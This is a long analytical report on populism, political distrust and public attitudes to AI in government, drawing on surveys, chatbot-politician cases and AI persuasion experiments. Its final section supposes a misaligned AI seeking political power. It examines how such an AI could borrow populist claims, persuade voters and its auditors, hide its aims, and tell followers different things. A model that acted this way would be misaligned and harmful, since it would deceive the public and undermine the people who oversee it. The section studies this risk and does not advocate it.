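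The problem also affects the nine-country survey in which people with stronger anti-establishment attitudes tended to support Orbán less. One of its questions was about selfish politicians. A Fidesz voter who thought that Brussels and liberal professors were robbing Hungary could honestly have disagreed that politicians are selfish. Orbán's supporters may therefore have been more hostile to elites than the survey suggests.

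Researchers could ask about many kinds of elite, but the questionnaire would be very long, and the relevant enemies vary from country to country. They could also ask about "the elite" and let respondents decide who that is, but then two people might give the same answer while one is thinking of a bank and the other of a trade union.

### Would people let the leader close parliament?

The claim that hostile institutions hold the real power can also make people more willing to let a president override those institutions. Bessen (2024) tested this in *Populist Discourse and Public Support for Executive Aggrandizement in Latin America*. "Executive aggrandizement" means that a president or prime minister takes power from the institutions meant to check them. Bessen argues that populist speech makes this more acceptable by presenting the president as the people's true representative and the opposition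 in other institutions as corrupt.

Bessen first compared surveys across Latin America with a measure of populism in presidents' language. Where presidents spoke in more populist terms, people were more willing to let the president close congress or the supreme court. The connection was strongest among the president's own supporters. But a crisis or an unpopular congress could have produced both the speeches and the opinions.

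The survey experiment in Ecuador addresses that weakness because Bessen chose which language people encountered. Both populist and anti-elitist language made Ecuadorians more supportive of a hypothetical president who closed the legislature. Yet attacks on the elite gained candidates no votes on average in the pooled experiments on voting. Such attacks may do more to discredit the institutions that could restrain a president than to attract voters. But survey respondents who approve of a hypothetical closure might react differently if soldiers surrounded the real legislature.

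People may also support a stronger president because they expect their own side to hold the office. Şaşmaz, Yagci and Ziblatt (2022), in *How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances*, tested this kind of calculation in Turkey and found that some voters changed their view of presidential power according to their preferred leader's chances of winning. Both explanations could be true, since a voter might want a strong president for partisan reasons and find a more respectable justification in populist speech.

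Believing in the people doesn't by itself make someone want an unchecked president. Lyne, Ingles and colleagues (2024), in *Populist Attitudes and Support for Democracy*, found that Latin American bureaucrats with favourable attitudes to the people consistently supported democracy, including checks on the executive. Those with a Manichaean outlook, which treats politics as a struggle between good and evil, supported democracy less and wanted the executive to have more power. Bureaucrats may think differently from the general public, but if they don't, Joan's faith in the people of the county might lead her to defend the hospital's independent auditors, unless her candidate convinces her that the auditors are wicked.

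## Do citizens who distrust politicians want an AI to decide instead?

Distrust of politicians could make people either more willing or less willing to let an AI decide. Suppose a county offers to replace its hospital board with an AI system that schedules operations and spends the budget. One resident might welcome it because it has no relatives to give contracts to and no election to win. Another might object that nobody in the county chose it, that it will never be a patient there, and that the company behind it is on another continent.

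Anna and Joan distrust the board equally, but they could disagree about replacing it with an AI. Anna expects no better of anyone else in charge, so she has little to lose. Joan wants the people of the county in charge, and an AI wouldn't give her that any more than the board did. The surveys so far suggest that distrust like Anna's does little to make people want an AI in charge, and that a belief like Joan's makes them want it less.

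### Will and expertise

Caramani's *Will vs. Reason* (2017) compares populism and technocracy as pure types. Both are alternatives to party government, in which rival parties offer programmes, voters choose between them, and the winners have to answer for the results. Populists and technocrats both see parties as factions that put part of society before the whole. They believe society has a single common interest, which someone can discover without bargaining. They want nothing to stand between the people and those who pursue that interest, and they see little need for voters or courts to hold them to account. Populists think the people would only be punishing themselves by doing so, while technocrats think the people aren't competent to judge.

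Populists look to the will of the people to find the common interest, while technocrats look to reason and scientific method. The other differences in the table follow from this one.

| | Populism | Technocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answer | What the people want | What experts work out |
| Voters' knowledge | Enough to decide | Too little to decide |
| The public's part | Constant mobilisation, for example through plebiscites | Occasional and indirect involvement |
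| Why people trust those in charge | "They are like us" | "They are not like us" |

Caramani was writing about human rulers, but an AI seems to belong almost entirely in the right-hand column, because it is plainly not like us and the usual argument for it is that it can find better answers. If so, populists should find an AI the wrong remedy, even though they share the technocrats' complaint about parties. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because populist leaders largely decide for themselves what the people want. As Caramani points out, they have vast freedom to do so, and their followers hand over decisions about as completely as technocrats would want citizens to.

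Some politicians promise to carry out what ordinary people want and also say they have the skill to do it, often from a career in business. This combination is known as technopopulism or technocratic populism. These politicians accuse the established parties of incompetence as much as theft. The sociologist Carlos de la Torre used the term "technocratic populism" for the government of Correa in Ecuador, an economist who attacked rule by the parties. Populism and technocracy can be combined because both assume that there is one right course and that parties are in the way. An AI could also be presented as knowing both what everyone wants and how to provide it.

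### Six jobs for an AI in German politics

The most detailed test of these ideas comes from König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*. He surveyed 1,115 people from an online panel that represented Germans aged 18 to 74. After a short introduction to AI, they rated six uses of it on a five-point scale, bearing in mind that the technology would probably improve. The AI could:

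1. handle routine administrative tasks
2. handle complex administrative tasks
3. inform political decisions, for example in ministries
4. help members of parliament decide
5. take decisions that politicians would otherwise take
6. stand for election.

(The last was not pure fantasy, since an "AI" candidate had already run for mayor in a Tokyo district.)

Support fell as the AI's authority rose. Only using AI for routine administration scored above the midpoint of the scale, and even using it to advise politicians scored rather low. Only about one in ten respondents were at the midpoint or higher on letting an AI take politicians' decisions or stand for election. People view human experts in a similar way. König cites research which found that citizens like experts to design and carry out policies but not to make the final decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys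 and experiments, describes an earlier German experiment in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting of AI that supported human decision-makers.

König also asked what kind of democracy people wanted. He distinguished five views and compared how willing supporters of each were to let an AI replace politicians.

| View of democracy | Main idea | Willingness to let an AI replace politicians |
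|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Many views are legitimate, and people can always contest decisions | Lower, with the strongest link of the five |
| Populist | Politics should carry out the people's one true will directly | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts should find the best decisions | No clear link |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians should be left to get on with it | Higher |
| Majoritarian-relativist | All opinions are equally valid, and government should give people what they currently want | Higher |

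The people most open to an AI in power were therefore those who wanted acceptable results and didn't much mind how they got them. Liberals and populists disagree about almost everything else in the table, but both care where a decision comes from.

The most surprising result is the lack of a link between wanting experts to rule and wanting AI to rule, because many scholars had assumed that the two went together. In 2008, most citizens in 19 of the 27 European Union countries viewed decision-making by experts positively, but committed technocrats are rarer. Bertsou and Caramani, in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, sorted citizens of nine European democracies into technocratic, populist and party-democratic groups, and the technocratic share ranged from 6.5 per cent in Germany to 19 per cent in Greece.

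König suggests that people who favour experts are thinking of human ones, which is plausible. But his measure of technocracy was not very strong. Its three statements were only acceptably consistent with one another, and one of them, used by itself, had a weak positive link with support for AI rule. His statistics may also understate how much technocrats favour AI that advises politicians. They were keener on it than others were until König adjusted for people's general optimism about AI. If people are optimistic about AI because they trust technical expertise, the adjustment removes some of the effect he was looking for.

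That general optimism was by far the best predictor of support for AI in administration and as an adviser, while views of democracy hardly mattered. Optimism mattered less than half as much for support for AI that replaces politicians. All the factors in the analysis explained 41 per cent of the variation in support for administrative AI, but only 16 per cent for AI that replaces politicians.

Discontent explained very little of the support for replacing politicians with AI. König measured satisfaction with the way democracy works, trust in five institutions, and a sense that politicians don't represent people like oneself. Only dissatisfaction with democracy had a statistically significant link with that support, and the link was weak. Distrust of institutions had a similar link when he tested it separately. König concludes that citizens are very unlikely to call for AI as a *deus ex machina*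 if politics gets worse. That is a bold forecast to base on a single survey, but few of the distrustful respondents in it wanted AI to replace politicians.

### The half of populism that König left out

König measured populism with three statements expressing the idea that the people have one true will and that politics should realise it as directly as possible. None of them accused the elite of corruption. He left out anti-elitism because he wanted to compare what kind of democracy people prefer, and his measures of the other four views contained no complaints about politicians. If he had included such complaints only in the populism measure, he couldn't have told whether populists disliked AI because of their ideal of democracy or their anger at the people in office. He therefore measured discontent separately.

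This was a good choice for comparing ideals, but it means the result describes people who believe in a general will, whether or not they think the elite is corrupt. Wuttke and colleagues count people as populists only if they hold every component of populism, so many of König's populists may not qualify by that standard.

König in effect compared people who were alike in the other ways he measured. People like Joan were less willing to let an AI replace politicians than people like Anna, who is just as discontented but doesn't believe that the people have a single will. People like Anna, in turn, differed little from people like her contented neighbour, who shares her view of democracy. Neither result directly compares Joan with the neighbour, who differs from her in both respects. Joan's belief in the people's will should make her less willing to accept an AI, and her anger at the board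 might make her slightly more willing. Since discontent had so little influence, she is probably less willing overall. But belief and discontent might have a different effect together, and König didn't report a test of that.

He had himself noted that people who think elites serve only themselves might want to replace them, "possibly even with AI". His summary that populists "appear to be against AI in political decision making" is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The survey does link belief in a popular will to opposition to AI rule, at least in Germany.

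### Did half of Europe want an AI in parliament?

Two polls by IE University in Spain seem to contradict König. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports that in the first, from 2019, a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre responsible, said this "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians". In the second, from 2021, about half of Europeans seemed to want AI in parliament. König reports that approval ranged from about 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain, while Lowyat's *Survey most Europeans favour replacing lawmakers with artificial intelligence* reports that 69 per cent of the British and 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. Lowyat gives the total sample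 as 2,769 people in 11 countries, about 250 per country on average, so each national figure could easily be off by six points.

The wording of the 2021 question is a bigger problem. Respondents had to say whether they favoured reducing the number of members of parliament in their country and giving those seats to an AI. Because this combines two proposals, someone might say yes just to have fewer politicians, without caring what happened to the empty seats. If 10 per cent of respondents said yes because they wanted an AI in parliament, and another 40 per cent mainly because they wanted fewer politicians, the poll would show 50 per cent support for AI.

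The answers are still useful, since the prospect of an AI evidently didn't stop these people from saying yes. But they can't show whether distrust creates a demand for AI, because the question combines AI with a smaller parliament, which distrustful people also want. When König asked about AI making decisions in place of politicians, without mentioning the size of parliament, support was far lower.

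*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes another gap. In a 2024 study, more than 60 per cent of respondents would approve of a system in which AI had 25 per cent of the weight in decisions and politicians had 75 per cent. Yet in a 2022 election, a candidate known as the "AI Mayor" received only 516 votes. The two results can be reconciled. Politicians can always outvote an AI with a quarter of the weight, so it is closer to König's adviser than to his replacement for politicians. Most fringe candidates also get very few votes, whatever they promise.

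### What has changed since people began using AI

König's survey and the IE polls were conducted before most people had used a chatbot. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, provide the closest recent comparison, with surveys of 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. They asked about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and about "AI or robots" that decide in politicians' place. People in both countries were cautious, and much preferred AI that helps politicians to AI that replaces them. British respondents opposed replacement especially strongly. In *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), the same researchers similarly found that people in both countries were relatively open to AI for routine work but less so for complex or discretionary decisions. Familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to have removed the limit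 that König found.

In the parliamentary surveys, people who trusted the government were more accepting of AI. One would expect the opposite if distrustful citizens wanted a machine to replace their rulers. One likely reason is that the government would have to choose the AI, pay for it and set its aims, so people who think ministers are corrupt would have no reason to trust it. In König's data, by contrast, people with little trust in institutions were slightly more open to replacing politicians. The direction of the relationship differs, but neither result suggests that distrust creates much demand for AI rule.

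Opinions of AI itself mattered more, as they had in Germany. People who considered AI useful and felt able to use it were more supportive, and people who feared it were less supportive. Political ideology had no consistent effect. Right-leaning people were more supportive in Britain, but in Japan the connection was weak or reversed.

Another survey experiment suggests that even a distrustful public has little desire for AI to make government decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), respondents read about the use of AI in tax, welfare or bail decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement was only 3.0 that they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests, and 5.1 that "anonymous forces" made the decisions affecting their lives. Yet 49 per cent of the answers favoured less AI in government and only 19 per cent favoured more. These averages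 don't show what the most distrustful respondents wanted, but people who already feel ruled by anonymous forces might well see an AI as another such force.

Americans don't seem to think AI would do the job better either. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 of them in the spring how AI compared with professionals in various jobs. Only 12 per cent thought it was better at writing legislation, while 47 per cent thought it was worse and 25 per cent weren't sure. About a third trusted it to make unbiased decisions, and under a quarter trusted it to make ethical ones. An argument for AI over corrupt politicians would rest mainly on its lack of bias, but 56 per cent had little or no trust in AI even to be unbiased.

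### Do people in weaker democracies trust AI more?

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) seems to offer better evidence that disappointed citizens turn to machines. It combines a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries with a 0-to-10 index of democracy. In less democratic countries, people were more accepting of AI, considered it more trustworthy and trusted it more. After the researchers accounted for income, education, knowledge of AI and other differences, a country five points lower on the index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on the survey's scales. The results for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness remained statistically significant, but the result for trust did not.

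The survey asked about AI in general rather than AI in government, and the analysis compares whole countries. It therefore can't show whether the people within a country who like AI are those who distrust their politicians or those who trust them. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of eight European countries in which citizens of flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI than citizens of full democracies, but also trusted government bodies more. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions may question an opaque machine less, and that people who defer to authority may also defer to AI. If so, the pattern reflects acceptance of power rather than distrust of politicians.

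Distrust may also be a result of AI rather than a reason to want it. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) describes research by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs on more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less active in politics. General pessimism could have explained this link, so the researchers also ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaced human workers or created new jobs. Those who read about replacement had less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI.

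So there may soon be more distrustful citizens, and AI may be one of the reasons. It would be odd if many of them wanted an AI to make decisions instead of politicians, though the experiments didn't test this. They may be more likely to withdraw from politics, as Anna did.

### Whose machine is it?

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show that an AI that sought to decide in politicians' place could count on little goodwill. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share at 64 per cent. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies' building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Voters also don't think politicians are dealing with the danger. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*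 (2026) cites a poll in which most wanted the government to write new rules.

In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. A Republican was president at the time, so the party with more reason to distrust the government was also more worried about AI. This fits the British and Japanese results, but it is weak evidence because the parties differ in many other ways.

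Many people think AI belongs to the elite, which would be a problem for an AI seeking power, as would fear of the technology. *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults from December 2025. Of those surveyed, 68 per cent thought AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", and 10 per cent thought it would benefit the working or middle class. "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," said Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, without any prompting from a politician. In an older survey of 142 countries, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 47 per cent of business and government executives were positive about AI decision-making, against 35 per cent of manufacturing and service workers.

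Eighty per cent of the British respondents also distrusted the government's ability to control AI, yet 78 per cent wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. Their distrust of the state evidently didn't make them want to leave AI unregulated, let alone put it in charge. They had a much better opinion of independent regulators than of AI companies.

*What the UK public thinks about AI* argues that distrust determines which party anxious voters choose. Those who think the government can still act tend to go to the Greens, while those who have given up on it go to Reform UK, the right-wing populist party. The regional figures don't support this very well. Reform gained 11 points in the East Midlands, where 64 per cent of people had no trust at all in the government on AI, but 21 points in Scotland, where only 51 per cent had none. The argument works better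 for groups of people with similar attitudes. Heavy users of AI who distrusted the government but thought the system could be repaired were moving to the Greens. People who hardly used AI and had lost faith in the establishment were moving to Reform, so both groups were looking for a change of politicians.

Both groups also dislike the very rich. When survey respondents had to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth, 63.5 per cent overall chose to rein in billionaires.

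| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

*What the UK public thinks about AI* concludes that campaigners could unite left and right by presenting AI regulation as a check on billionaires. That may be true, but the choice as described doesn't mention AI. It shows that Green and Reform voters share a suspicion of great wealth, not that they would agree on a particular AI law. The majority among Reform voters is also only 55 per cent, which leaves a large minority for opponents to try to persuade.

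The result is a bigger problem for an AI claimant than it is a help to campaigners. The companies that build the strongest AI systems are among the richest in the world. If one of them offered an AI as an honest alternative to politicians, many distrustful voters would probably see it as the billionaires' candidate.

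## Which parts of the populist repertoire could an AI reproduce?

Many AI researchers worry that a system could end up with aims its makers did not intend, a failure they call misalignment. Such a system might seek political support, because people control the electricity, computers and laws it would depend on. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write that misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence consequential decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit it. They don't discuss an AI that courts voters, but that would be the same tactic on a larger scale. An AI could try to borrow the claims and methods that populist leaders use to turn distrustful people into supporters.

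A chatbot can produce any populist language, so the harder question is whether people would believe it from an AI. Much of the evidence is about human politicians, and the table marks which conclusions about AI are inferred from it.

| Part of the repertoire | Could an AI reproduce it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The message | Yes | Experiments with AI |
| Having no self-interest | Yes, until people ask who is behind the AI | Experiments with AI, chatbot candidates |
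| Belonging to the people | Only with human help | Inference from human leaders |
| Suffering, and paying a price for defiance | Doubtful | Inference from human leaders |
| Knowing the general will | It could summarise opinions, but only people could authorise it | Chatbot candidates, a court ruling |
| The direct bond | Contact yes, loyalty doubtful | Experiments with AI, and inference |
| Finding new enemies in office | Doubtful | Inference from human leaders |

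### The message

An AI may start to use more populist language without being asked to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write campaign messages for real candidates, based on the candidates' biographies. Twenty simulated voters, played by another model, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou retrained the two models on the winning messages. The retrained models won 52 to 55 per cent of contests against their earlier versions. The share of messages containing populist rhetoric rose from 27 to 30 per cent for one model and from 23 to at most 25 per cent for the other. Disinformation also increased, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

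The increase is small, and no human voters took part. El and Zou also use "populist" loosely. One of their examples, a line about "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", attacks political opponents but mentions neither a corrupt elite nor a united people.

There is much better evidence that AI can persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Talking with a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a short message by the same model.

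The researchers compared eight ways of instructing the models. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. So the models were most persuasive when they argued like the technocrat at the county hospital. But the instructions came from general theories of persuasion, not from populism, so the result doesn't show that the people-versus-elite frame would fail for an AI. An AI could also combine the frame with evidence, for example by calling the hospital board crooks and then listing forty suspicious contracts.

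Tailoring added little when Hackenburg and Tappin's team tested it, despite a common fear that AI will tailor a grievance to every citizen. The team gave models a person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions facts such as age, ideology and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. But even the untailored models were replying to whatever the person wrote, so the result shows only that having information about a person beforehand adds little to a conversation with them. Adapting to what they say may still be useful.

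In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with talented human persuaders. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
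| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

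This advantage would matter little in a slogan or at a rally, because it depends on people reading a lot of text. The participants typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, and they were taking part in a paid survey. The effects also faded over the next five to ten months, the AI's from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

AI can also change what people do. In the same series of experiments, it raised gifts to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour in experiments including petitions. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points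 towards her in about six minutes.

In each of these cases, the AI argued for a policy, a charity or a human candidate, so participants never had to decide whether to give power to the AI itself. People would have to make that decision about an AI claimant, meaning an AI presented as a rightful holder of political authority.

### Would chatbots weaken populism instead?

The philosopher Dan Williams expects chatbots to work against populism. In a March 2026 essay, quoted at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), he argues that social media moved influence from experts to the masses and that language models, which he calls a "technocratising force", are moving it back. AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, so partisan or false answers could hurt their sales and reputation and expose them to legal risk.

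Williams also thinks chatbots deliver expert opinion better than experts do. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he says they answer each person's own questions, never tire and don't make people feel looked down on. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* found some support for the theory when he tested the most widely used chatbots on political and social questions. All of them nudged people away from extreme positions and closer to experts' views, though Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right.

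Commercial pressure explains why today's chatbots favour expert opinion, but it doesn't apply to a system with other aims, and patience, speed and a wide store of facts would make an AI persuasive in any direction. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that deliberately biased chatbots often persuaded people by changing how those people framed a topic. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a training method that rewarded persuasion raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial one. Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When El and Zou rewarded models for winning votes instead of for being right, the models became slightly more populist.

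Williams claims only an effect "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more. His argument still suggests one safeguard. If an AI claimant told Joan that hospital waits were falling, she could check with a rival company's chatbot. A populist AI could reply that billionaires own the rival, but it would still have to persuade her to distrust a source that had probably been useful to her.

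### A politician with nothing to gain

Promoters of AI politicians usually begin by saying that a machine can't be corrupt. Silvija Vuković's *Chatbot politicians* examines several such cases. The table also draws on Hearing's *A.I. chatbot is leading a Danish political party and setting its policies* (2022) and DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

| AI | Place and year | How people presented it |
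|---|---|---|
| SAM | New Zealand, 2017 | A neutral representative of all New Zealanders |
| Alisa | Russia, 2018 | A source of "rational decisions" from clear algorithms |
| Michihito Matsuda's robot | Tama, Tokyo, 2018 | A maker of policy from citizens' own opinions and requests |
| Leader Lars | Denmark, 2022 | The voice of the 20 per cent who don't vote |
| Diella | Albania, 2025 | A minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible" |

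Vuković considers the case for AI politicians populist because their supporters contrast corrupt or stupid humans with a machine that has no selfish interests and champions the will of the people. Vuković also interviewed Leader Lars, the chatbot at the head of Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective helped create. It said that political elites "are often out of touch with the needs of the population" and claimed to understand people's problems better than humans do, because emotions and prejudices did not influence it.

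That is anti-elitism, but the rest of the conversation doesn't fit the definition of populism well. Lars denied being a populist and, if citizens disagreed, promised to "try to find a compromise that satisfies both sides". A coder using holistic grading would probably give the conversation a 0, because Lars accepted that the people might not share a single will. Matsuda comes closer, because he called human politicians corrupt and thought a machine could read what everyone wanted. Most of these cases are better described as technocratic populism.

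Some evidence suggests people do find AI more objective. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read an argument against their own view, and the researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who thought an AI had written it were more open to the argument, more willing to share it or look for more information, and less hostile to the other side. They assumed an AI was well informed, less biased and not trying to persuade them.

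People can be receptive to an argument without accepting it, and they would find it hard to keep making the last of those assumptions about an AI that was asking for power. Most Americans in the YouGov poll had little or no trust in AI to be unbiased. The two findings are compatible because Lu and her colleagues compared AI with a human opponent, whom people may trust even less.

People can also learn to be suspicious. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds. In one experiment, some also learned the motives of the specific model they would talk to. Labels alone seem less effective. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect.

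The claim to have no self-interest is also weak because the people who built the AI may have relatives to enrich, even if the AI has none. Diella was supposed to fight corruption in Albania's public contracts. A year after Diella's appointment, the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The opposition had suspected from the start that the government would use Diella to hide graft, as AM 920 The Answer's *Albania's AI 'minister' makes its debut with an address to parliament* reports.

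If an AI had hidden aims, the claim would be false. It would be what Hahl and colleagues call a special-access lie, because listeners couldn't check it. The lie would work until someone exposed it, and supporters would then have no reason to admire it as an act of defiance.

### Being one of the people, and suffering for them

Followers can see even a billionaire as one of the people, so an AI wouldn't need to resemble the average voter. But human leaders, however rich, are citizens of the same country as their followers, grow old there and may one day need its hospitals. A resident could object that an AI will never be a patient, and better wording wouldn't change that fact.

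Diella has no nationality, so the Albanian government tried to make it seem Albanian by showing it as a woman in traditional dress. Vuković accepts that a chatbot can't claim to be one of the people in the physical sense, though it can promise to work for them. That promise is closer to technocracy than to populism. Vuković also imagines a future populism in which "the people" need not be human, but no AI politician has yet shown that voters would accept the idea.

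Suffering is even harder for an AI to reproduce. Perón's supporters could imagine how he had suffered in exile. Diella's first speech to the Albanian parliament, in September 2025, also appealed to suffering. According to *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, it complained that critics had called it unconstitutional and that "this has hurt me, not for myself" but for the citizens it had served. A human minister who said this might win some sympathy. Listeners who doubt that a program can be hurt have no reason to sympathize, and may think somebody is trying to manipulate them. It is also unclear who wrote the speech. Dawn's *'Minister' generated by AI addresses Albania's legislature* (2025) could not establish where it came from.

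An AI would have trouble reproducing defiance too. An obvious lie can make a human demagogue seem authentic to people with a grievance, but many people would take an equally obvious falsehood from a chatbot for a malfunction. To see it as defiance, they would have to believe that the chatbot knew the truth and chose to break the rules, which they readily believe of a politician.

It is also unclear what an AI would have to lose. It has no career or invitations to give up. Its developer could restrict, retrain or delete it, and if that happened just after the AI accused the developer of cheating the public, some people might well see it as a martyr. Others would suspect a publicity stunt, or point out that the company could restore a copy within hours.

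If being unacceptable to the establishment matters more than having sacrificed something, an AI denounced by both ministers and its own makers would still qualify as an outsider. It is unknown whether aggrieved voters would count it as one of their own. The effect in Hahl and colleagues' experiments appeared only among people who already shared a group with the liar.

### Knowing what the people want

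An AI could listen to far more people than any politician. Matsuda, who stood for mayor as the human proxy for his robot, argued that elections would become unnecessary because AI would "automatically detect the political will of every single person". But an accurate summary of what people want could expose the disagreement that populists deny. Suppose an AI interviews 10,000 residents about the county hospital, and 4,100 want the closed operating theatres reopened first, 3,300 want more cancer beds and 2,600 want lower taxes. This is what Rousseau called the will of all, the sum of individual wishes. To announce a single general will, the AI would have to choose for the residents as freely as any human populist does, by siding with the largest group, inventing a compromise or deciding what residents would want if they thought harder.

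The interviews might also change the answers. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI that argued for it. Suppose 400 residents in every 1,000 favour closing a ward and 600 oppose it. If the AI converted 48 per cent of the opponents and lost no supporters, 688 would favour the plan. The AI could then truthfully report that most people agreed with it. Most of the shift would probably fade within months, but the ward might have closed by then. An AI could also influence the result without trying to persuade anyone. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' summaries of historical events can shift political opinions.

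Even a perfect summary of people's views wouldn't give the AI a right to decide for them, just as a surgeon who knows exactly what a patient wants still needs the patient's consent. The Synthetic Party had said that it embodied the values of a fifth of Denmark's population, and it based its programme on the policies of fringe parties from the previous forty years. In October 2022, a few weeks before the election, it reportedly had 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed to stand. Many of the people it claimed to speak for had presumably never heard of it, so even if it described their views accurately, they had not authorised it to represent them.

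Albania's Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion about Diella. According to Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026), the court let Diella stay in government, rejecting a challenge from 39 members of parliament partly because they had no standing to bring it. It also found that Diella was not legally a minister or other officeholder whose appointment it could review, despite the wording of the decrees. The court held that Diella was a structure for which the prime minister, Edi Rama, was responsible, and that using a technological tool could not create or transfer official powers.

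Chávez and Orbán also claimed to know the people's will, but they had won elections and could point to votes when someone challenged them. An AI that can't stand for election would need a referendum, or a human who had won an election, to do the same.

### A separate conversation with every follower

An AI could talk with each follower individually, which Chávez could not do even in television addresses that lasted hours. Vuković notes that anyone could reach Leader Lars on the messaging service Discord, and thinks that such conversations create a sense of closeness. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the campaigns of human politicians in the United States are also trying out AI text messages to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

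Private conversations would make it easy for an AI to tell each person what they want to hear. It could tell a hip patient that the people want more operating theatres and a cancer patient that the people want more cancer beds. Both might be pleased, but if they compared conversations they would see two versions of what is supposed to be the people's single will. Leader Lars was inconsistent in this way about a trivial matter. When Vuković asked about its favourite film, it said that it had none but liked *Ex Machina*. It later told somebody else that its favourite was *The Matrix*.

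Politicians have long told different audiences different things, but a chatbot leaves each user a written record of what it said. Outsiders can also look for such differences systematically. *AI Pandering* (2026) used AI-played users with different political views to test whether ChatGPT and Grok gave them different pictures of politics.

An AI could avoid the contradiction by being equally vague with everyone, as Perón was in his letters from exile. But people can keep questioning a chatbot. When users asked Leader Lars how much taxes would have to rise to pay for its proposed basic income, it answered that this would depend on the state of the economy. A vague AI would also give fewer facts, and AI is persuasive because it gives many. The simplest solution would be to tell everyone the same thing, since tailoring messages added very little persuasive effect in the experiments.

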